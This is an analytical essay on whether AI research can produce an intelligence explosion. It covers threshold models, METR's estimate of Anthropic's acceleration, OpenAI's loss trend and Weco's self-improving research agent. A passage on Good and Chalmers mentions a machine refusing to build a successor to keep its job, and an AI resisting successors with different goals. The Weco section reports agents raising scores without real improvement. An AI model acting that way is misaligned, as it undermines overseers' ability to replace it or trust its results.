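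The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, thought that Good had missed the most disturbing consequence of his own argument. An ultraintelligent machine "would not be humankind's 'tool'", any more than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had at least seen the problem, since he said the machine would be the last invention people need ever make only if it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Vinge's comparison also assumes that the machine would have purposes of its own, as people do, which the argument doesn't prove. A machine that was superb at design but did nothing until asked could still be a tool. However, by Amdahl's law, the time it spent waiting for people would limit how much it could speed up progress, so an unlimited explosion would need the kind of machine Vinge describes.

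Vinge himself thought that closer partnerships between people and computers might reach superhuman ability more easily than AI alone, because people already have the abilities that are hardest to build. In 1993 he wrote that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed, among other things, letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Such partnerships have made people far more capable, but the person will eventually be the slowest part of the team unless the technology also speeds up the brain.

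The law would also apply if people were removed from the process. Progress would then be limited by whatever still takes time, such as training a model, building a factory or waiting for a biology experiment. Vinding argues that a million times as many programmers would soon run short of chips and energy, so further progress would again depend on growing the whole economy. Yudkowsky would answer that an intelligent system, unlike a uranium brick, looks for ways around an obstacle. For example, it could write software that needs fewer chips, which would postpone the shortage, though nobody knows by how much.

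### Doing a task and getting better at it

Walsh thinks one of the strongest arguments against a singularity is that being able to do a task is different from being able to improve at it. Chalmers had written that people would probably be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced human-level AI. Walsh asks why that should be likely. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but recognising speech had not made them any better at learning. People had worked out each improvement to the learning algorithms, with difficulty.

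A compiler is a simple example of a tool that can improve itself once but not repeatedly. It translates a program into instructions that a chip can run, and a good one produces fast instructions. Programmers often have a compiler translate itself, which can give them a faster compiler. Repeating the process gains nothing, because the faster compiler uses the same methods and so produces the same instructions, only sooner.

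AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. According to Scientific American, it improved in days by as much as a person might in a lifetime, and beat earlier versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the best human players. But it was getting better at Go, and the rule it learned by stayed the same throughout.

Thorstad finds a similar confusion in Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers notes that the fairly small difference between Turing and an average person was enough to produce a computer rather than nothing of importance. But some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. If so, the example concerns skill at design rather than intelligence, and it's far from obvious that Turing's advantage in design was small.

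The distinction between doing a task and improving learning matters less when the task is AI research, because a system that finds better ways to train models does both. Chalmers's programming version of the argument relies on this kind of ability, so Walsh's speech recogniser is not a counterexample to it. Walsh's claim that only people improve learning algorithms is also out of date, since AI agents now develop training methods.

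For growth to continue, an improvement must help the system that made it, or its successor, make further improvements. Chen and colleagues' agents trained other models to flatter less, but that doesn't necessarily make those models better researchers. An agent that finds a cheaper way to train the next research agent does meet the condition. Walsh was right that nobody can take this for granted, and we can settle it by looking at which improvements AI systems make.

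He also argued from human experience, noting that people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning, and that average intelligence test scores rose only slowly over the last century. Yudkowsky's point about brains is a fair reply, since nobody can open a brain and change its learning rule, while programmers or agents can edit and test the code for an AI system's learning rule.

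### One mind or many people?

Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that computers won't make themselves smarter. Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, reports that Chiang finds an intelligence explosion less plausible the more closely he examines its assumptions. Chiang thinks recursive self-improvement does happen, but in human civilisation as a whole rather than in individuals, as de Vries explains in *Until Its Time Comes*.

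That is a convincing description of how technology has advanced, and it fits Naam's account of Intel and the suggestion in Foresight's essay that science grows through shared methods. It also weakens Good's argument, which compares the machine with the cleverest individual, because the machine would be competing with a very large number of people who have libraries, laboratories and suppliers.

But the improving system could be a group rather than a single mind. A company can run thousands of copies of a model that read one another's results, as Chen and colleagues' agents did in groups of five. Barak accepted in 2017 that simulating a large enough population of average people, at a high enough speed, would speed up scientific discovery. If Chiang is right that numbers and sharing matter more than individual brilliance, such a group may be easier to build than Good's machine, because it needs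 many competent researchers but no genius.

Copies of a model are a poor substitute for a civilisation in that they may all miss the same thing. Scientists have different training, interests and blind spots, so one often notices what another has missed. A population of AI researchers would also depend on everyone else for its electricity, chips and instruments. Chiang's argument is therefore strong against a program that improves itself in isolation, but weaker against a large and varied group of agents in a well-supplied laboratory.

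### Do the gains keep up?

Thorstad is willing to suppose that machines may approach human intelligence. Believers in a singularity expect machine intelligence to keep growing after that, fast enough and for long enough to make machines many times more intelligent than people. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and finds little evidence for it.

Thorstad's main reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, leaving the deeper, warier ones. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Replacing human researchers with AI doesn't bring back the easy ideas, so Thorstad expects AI researchers to face the same problem. Turing is also a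 bad example for Chalmers, because he worked when there were still many easy ideas left to find.

Fast growth can also stop. World population once grew so quickly that a well-known 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Late in 2026, it is a little over eight billion, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at about 11 billion around 2100.

But harder problems don't necessarily slow progress. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors while research productivity fell, because they put in so much more effort. That required hiring more researchers, which limits how fast effort can grow. If AI does the research, each improvement can add to the effort by making the researchers better, faster or cheaper to copy. The outcome then depends on whether AI adds to research effort faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad's examples can't settle that,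 because none involves researchers who improve along with what they study.

Yudkowsky offers some evidence that better minds don't become steeply harder to produce. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison incredibly oversimplified. It also measures how hard the next step was for natural selection, and engineers may be searching a different set of designs.

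Thorstad's next argument is that exponential growth in computing power has brought at most linear gains in performance. He cites research that found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil. The evidence from games is weaker than it looks, because of the scale on which players measure strength. With a lead of d Elo points, a player's odds against an opponent, ignoring draws, are:

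odds of winning = 10^(d/400)

Each decade, a player who gains 400 Elo points per decade becomes ten times as likely, in terms of odds, to beat the same opponent, so the rating grows linearly while the odds grow exponentially. Neither is obviously the right measure of intelligence. Thorstad can still fairly ask believers in a singularity which measure they mean and why anything important should follow from its growth.

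He also stresses physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and each new factory costs billions. Such limits will eventually stop any explosion. But the brain's low power use shows that physics allows thinking machines far more efficient than today's data centres, and Chalmers considers it unlikely that evolution stopped near the best possible mind. There may be plenty of room above the human level even if transistors can't keep shrinking.

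Thorstad shows that nobody has established the proportionality thesis over many generations. This is unsurprising, because people have only just begun to build systems that help improve themselves. His case for giving the singularity thesis a very low probability is weaker, because it relies on growth in which people supplied nearly all the ideas. Even Vinding accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has at times risen rapidly.

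### What is the "self" in self-improvement?

In November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, the critic Eryk Salvaggio asked what "self" means in "recursive self-improvement" (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). He accepts that models have become much better at mathematics and programming, and attributes much of this to training that rewards answers a computer can check. But he doubts that this training gives them everything they need to improve themselves. In Chalmers's terms, programming ability might grow rapidly without the other abilities doing so.

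Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI agents to a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker, where the sound feeds back until it becomes a howl. Agents with the same training tend to choose the same tasks, so the loop needs variety from outside. In one experiment he describes, researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents handled the engineering but made little use of feedback and did not start again when an approach had clearly failed.

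This seems to conflict with *TasteVal*, in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human expert. But *TasteVal* fixed the problems in advance, while the agents working on the NeurIPS questions had to decide what evidence would settle them. The microphone comparison also fits some loops better than others. A proof checker, a stopwatch or a laboratory experiment gives the agents information they didn't already have, much as the results of games gave W. Ross Ashby's chess machine information its designer didn't have.

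Hardly any of the systems in this debate literally improve themselves. When one model helps to train the next, the older model stays the same. The laboratory improves, and it includes people, chips and software. By that standard, Intel was improving itself decades ago. If the whole of civilisation counts as the self, as Chiang suggests, recursive self-improvement is as old as writing. Good (1962) had already noticed the problem of where to draw the boundary. He wrote that if machines communicated closely enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.

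The mathematics of growth is the same whether each model builds the next or one model keeps rewriting itself, but the difference could affect what the machines do. Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He thought it could get around this by gradually adding new equipment to itself. Chalmers takes the problem more seriously, and considers a lack of motivation, or a deliberate decision to stop, the most likely reason for a singularity not to happen. An AI agent that cared about its own goals might hesitate to build a successor that could have different ones. A tool wouldn't have that concern, but it would begin the next round only when somebody asked it to.

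## How strong must the feedback be, and how strong is it now?

Suppose an AI system becomes 10% better at AI research, and each gain leads to another 0.8 times as large. The gains are 10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on, measured against the starting level. They shrink toward zero and add up to 50%. If each gain is instead 1.25 times as large as the one before, the gains are 10%, 12.5%, 15.6% and so on, and their total grows without limit.

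Let g be the first gain and k the size of each gain relative to the last. When k is below 1:

total gain = g / (1 − k)

In Walsh's example, each gain is half the one before, so k is 0.5. The first gain is 50%, and the system ends at double its starting level. The feedback threshold is k = 1, where every round adds as much as the one before.

| k | Total gain after 3 rounds | After 20 rounds | In the end |
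|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 24% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.95 | 29% | 128% | 200% |
| 1 | 30% | 200% | No limit |
| 1.25 | 38% | 3,429% | No limit |

After three rounds, it would be hard to tell a loop at 0.95 from one at 1. A loop below the threshold can also have a large effect, since at 0.95 a first gain of 10% eventually leads to triple the starting level.

The table is in rounds, not years. If k stays at 1.25 and each round takes a year, the yearly gain grows by 25% a year. That is exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. Ord shows that growth can have a mathematical singularity only if the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model takes weeks or months, so AI would need a much quicker way of improving itself for that to happen.

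### Burtsev's model

The number k combines several things that a laboratory could change separately. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar number, R, and splits it into three parts:

R = χa/σ

The recursive gain, a, is how much a small rise in AI's research ability would raise the productivity of later research if nothing got in the way. Operational closure, χ (chi), is the share of that gain, between 0 and 1, that remains after testing, training and release and reaches the next system. The hardening rate, σ (sigma), is how quickly research becomes less productive as the easier improvements run out. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

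Suppose a small improvement in an AI system could make later research 3% more productive, but only half of this benefit reaches the next system, and the remaining problems become 2% harder. R is then 0.5 × 3 / 2 = 0.75. If the laboratory reorganises its testing so that 80% of the benefit gets through, R rises to 1.2, although the AI is no more capable than before. The threshold therefore need not lie at the human level or at any other level of intelligence. People can remain part of a loop above the threshold, as long as they check and use the AI's results efficiently.

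Fast progress doesn't prove that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. Doubling its research budget makes it benefit from AI twice as fast but also use up the easier problems twice as fast, so R stays the same in Burtsev's basic model. A laboratory that has just crossed the threshold may look the same as one that is speeding up but still below it. Even with unlimited research effort, gains can't multiply by more than R in the time an improvement takes to reach the next system. If R is 1.25 and an improvement takes six months to reach the next system, gains grow by at most 56% a year.

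Burtsev ran the model with different values of a. Without feedback, human-level AI (AGI in the paper) arrives after 24 years and superintelligence after 96.

| Recursive gain (a) | Highest R reached | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

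When a is 3, R starts at 0.75, rises slightly above the threshold of 1 for a while, and is back at about 0.75 by the time the system reaches the human level. Even so, human-level AI arrives 11 years sooner. When a is 0.5, R never comes near the threshold, but the loop still brings superintelligence forward by 22 years.

Burtsev did not fit the model to data, so these dates are not forecasts. The 24-year baseline is loosely based on surveys of experts. Nobody has measured the other quantities, so Burtsev chose values that would produce different kinds of growth. R falls in the later years because each approach to AI has a ceiling in the model. A major scientific advance could raise that ceiling and start another period of rapid growth.

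Several laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose there are two laboratories, and each improvement at one leads to another improvement 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other, which reads the first laboratory's papers and hires some of its staff. Each laboratory's gains would fade if it worked in isolation, but with this exchange a gain of 1 at either laboratory leads to total gains of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next round, 1.21 in the one after that, and so on.

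In one of Burtsev's examples, three groups below the threshold share their results freely. They put in 20% less effort than in the baseline, but one of them gets from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years in a network of more secretive groups. These numbers are illustrative too, but the example shows that a regulator who checked each group separately could miss feedback that runs through all of them.

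### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

METR has made the most detailed public attempt to measure how much AI speeds up work at a leading laboratory. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

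The main measurement compares how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index rose before and after October 2025. METR estimates that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

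Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests the lower figure may arise because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work.

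Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80% figure. Researchers need chips to test their ideas as well as to train the final model, so Tadepalli uses a formula that counts both labour and the computing power for research:

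speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles its computing power for research, the total speedup is a factor of 2. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to give them more chips, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This matters for the feedback threshold because better AI doesn't produce the extra chips by itself. The company has to buy them, although better models may earn it the money.

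A commenter offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running page of comments that discussed METR's report in late 2026. The fastest pace of progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in 2024, mainly because OpenAI had begun training models to reason. Anthropic's pace didn't change in this way until late 2025, so its doubling may be the same one-time benefit from reasoning training, arriving a year or more later. This explanation is plausible because AI agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's acceleration. If it is right, Anthropic's pace should now stay roughly constant, whereas strong feedback would make it rise again.

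The amount of code that Anthropic produces also suggests that AI is helping. The company reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. According to Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. AI may write longer code than people do for the same job, and an increase in researchers' output may not speed up the models' progress by the same amount.

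### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and when the automation of research by AI is a plausible cause (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

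In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

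Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration, while Cotra thought it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold. It said it based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

This is a threshold for speed, not for feedback. A company could double its speed once by giving every researcher a good coding agent, then continue at that speed without accelerating further. Doubling the speed is a good reason for caution, since it halves the time available to prepare for each new capability, but it doesn't show that k has reached 1.

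### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's record of pre-training loss has a much sharper bend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the company's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the bend and about 14% a year after it. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

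gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers ordinary catching up the explanation that others need to beat. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition. The company could then have applied a large stock of human ideas and unused computing power all at once.

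If that account is right, the recent fall should be spread over the period in which the work built up. Two years at 0.022 a year and nine months at 0.156 a year add up to a fall of about 0.16, or 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier slope. The stall would also have made that earlier slope too shallow. But catching up can happen only once, so the explanation will become less convincing if the loss keeps falling as quickly through 2027.

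The trend in general capability indexes has not changed as sharply as the trend in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis about this gap that METR researchers published on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, such as the intermediate steps they write before answering, so a model could get much better at predicting the next token without improving as much on long problems. For now, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is not good evidence that AI research has become seven times as fast.

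### An agent that rewrites agents

Companies can repeat the loop faster by improving the software around a model instead of training a new one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this at Weco AI. The test started with a simple research agent that improves a program by trying many versions of it. Another agent, which Weco's engineers had developed over two years, proposed changes to the simple agent's code.

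After each change, the modified agent worked on a fixed set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget. The system graded the agent's solutions on data it had not seen, and kept the change only if the grade beat the previous best. The next change started from the best version. The language models inside the two agents stayed the same, so any real improvement had to come from the code.

In eight days the system tried 99 changes and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by the engineers' own agent. The system also made improvements in two other complete runs, keeping two changes in one and four in the other.

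The original agent always refined its best solution, rereading its whole history each time. The final version divides its effort among five strategies and works from short summaries. On most of the outside benchmarks, this made its prompts at least 40 times shorter, which left more of the budget for trying solutions. Some of the other changes did nothing useful. For example, Srikanth and colleagues found that a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored well by luck never changed its choice.

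The gains carried over to four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the changes, where the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent. One benchmark involved improving a weather forecasting model, a type of problem that none of the original tasks included. But an earlier version of the agent did better than the final one on two of the four, including weather forecasting. In a separate test of writing fast code for chips, the share of cases in which the agent improved its score without a matching improvement in real use fell from 55% to 32%. The engineers' agent did this in 39% of cases.

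These gains can feed on themselves only if a better research agent is also better at improving research agents. The main run didn't test this, because the engineers' agent proposed every change. Srikanth and colleagues later gave that job to the improved agent from step 47 and compared it with the engineers' agent, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The average final grade was 0.780 with the step 47 agent and 0.782 with the engineers' agent. There were too few runs, and they varied too much, to show which agent is better at the job. The successes in the main run, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, didn't come closer together either.

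The experiment also depended on a reliable way to grade the agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement works best with a strong outside check, such as a proof checker, and worst when a model grades its own output. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed standard. Leading companies may have gone further, but the survey could cover only published work.

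### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put k between 0.1 and 0.2, so a first gain of 10% would eventually grow to only 11% to 12.5%. Naam still expects AI to keep improving very quickly, because companies keep adding money, chips and people.

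His argument weighs the resources needed to keep up the pace against the help that better AI provides. We can reconstruct a calculation of this kind with two numbers. Let n be the factor by which research effort must grow each year to keep progress at the same speed, and m the factor by which better AI multiplies the output of that effort each year. Then:

k = ln(m) / ln(n)

This is another form of Burtsev's R, with the help that gets through divided by the growing difficulty. If m equals n, AI alone makes up for the growing difficulty, and k is 1.

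Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. If all that growth was necessary to keep up the pace, n is about 4. Naam's range then means that AI was adding between 15% and 32% to research output each year. These inputs are illustrative and may not be the ones he used.

METR's November estimate gives a new value for m. Suppose AI did little to speed up Anthropic's research before October 2025 and has accounted for 80% of the acceleration since then. If we measure that share on a logarithmic scale, a 1.9-fold speed-up gives m = 1.9^0.8, or about 1.67.

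| Speed-up at Anthropic | AI's contribution (m) | k if n is 4 | k if n is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.23 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1.9 times | 1.67 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 3 times | 2.41 | 0.63 | 1.27 |

With n at 4, the middle estimate implies that the loop needs to be 2.7 times stronger, not 5 to 10 times. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, k falls to 0.23 or less, and the loop needs to be at least 4.3 times stronger. METR's lowest plausible figure would leave k within Naam's range. The November data therefore suggest that Naam's estimate of the loop's strength is somewhat too pessimistic, but they don't refute it. Most combinations of these figures still put the loop below the threshold.

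The answer depends at least as much on n as on what AI contributed. If research effort only had to double each year to maintain the pace, the highest estimate of the speed-up would put the loop above the threshold. Nobody knows n well, because companies increased their computing power, staff and spending at the same time.

The research group Forethought reached a more favourable estimate in 2025. It measured research effort by the number of human researchers and found that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing. If software becomes three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubles, each doubling of researchers brings about 1.6 doublings of efficiency. At that rate, the gains would more than sustain themselves if AI did all the research. If we instead measure effort by computing power, and that grows fourfold a year, each doubling of effort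 brings only about 0.8 doublings of efficiency, and the gains would fade.

Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether extra researchers are useful without extra chips. The estimates also describe different situations. Naam's figure is for the loop in September 2026, when people still did much of the work, while Forethought considered what would happen once AI could do AI research. Both could be right if automating the last parts of the job makes the loop much stronger, as Amdahl's law suggests it might.

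### What could slow the loop down

Genewein and colleagues discuss several obstacles that could slow progress. AI companies may run out of good training data, although models might generate more by practising in simulations or the real world. Each new step in capability may also require far more computing power than the last, as Thorstad argues.

Money is another possible limit. Investment in AI hardware can't keep growing at its recent pace for long. Even without that growth, Genewein and colleagues expect better hardware and software to cut the cost of a fixed amount of AI work at least fourfold a year. After five years, the same budget would buy about 1,000 times as much work. But more advanced models may be so much larger that they use up most of the savings, and companies also need chips to serve their customers.

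People may remain a bottleneck as well. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is hard to specify but still necessary. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet release products only moderately faster. He also worries that researchers who use the same models will come up with similar ideas.

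His software example is a useful warning against counting lines of code. It is weaker evidence about AI research, where a company can measure whether a new training method works without waiting for customers to adopt it. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. Genewein and colleagues say it is unknown when the frictions will begin to matter, so they recommend tracking both the frictions and how much research AI does.

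### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most described a similar path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research, and finally carries out whole projects, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

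Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched AI overcome one supposed limit after another. Both groups have reasons to be biased. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and in which talk of an intelligence explosion could damage one's reputation. People who expect rapid progress tend to join the companies, and the companies need to impress investors.

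Eleven interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible constraint, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often thought having the ideas would be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, which fits models' later weak results on *TASTE*.

The interviews are better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and chose many because they had published on the subject or knew someone who had taken part. The interviews also predate the acceleration of 2026. Some participants were watching for AI that could complete projects of 40 hours or more, and they put the limit at the time at one or two hours. A few months later, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

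### From 2027 to 2040

The most dramatic forecasts assume that the recent acceleration will compound. If progress took a year to double in speed and the doublings then shortened as in Solomonoff's model, all the later doublings would fit into one more year. Cotra describes superintelligence within a year as the result of a "naive extrapolation" of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the possibility seriously because METR reported no strong diminishing returns. But we can't infer from a single doubling how long the next will take, and the time needed to train a model limits how short the intervals can become unless the method changes.

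According to Lorica, Pachocki of OpenAI thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030. Patel has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful at work as a result, so his forecast doesn't assume that today's models could already replace most office workers.

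The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone who accepted the 2040 estimate would therefore still have to prepare for the chance of an explosion within little more than two years.
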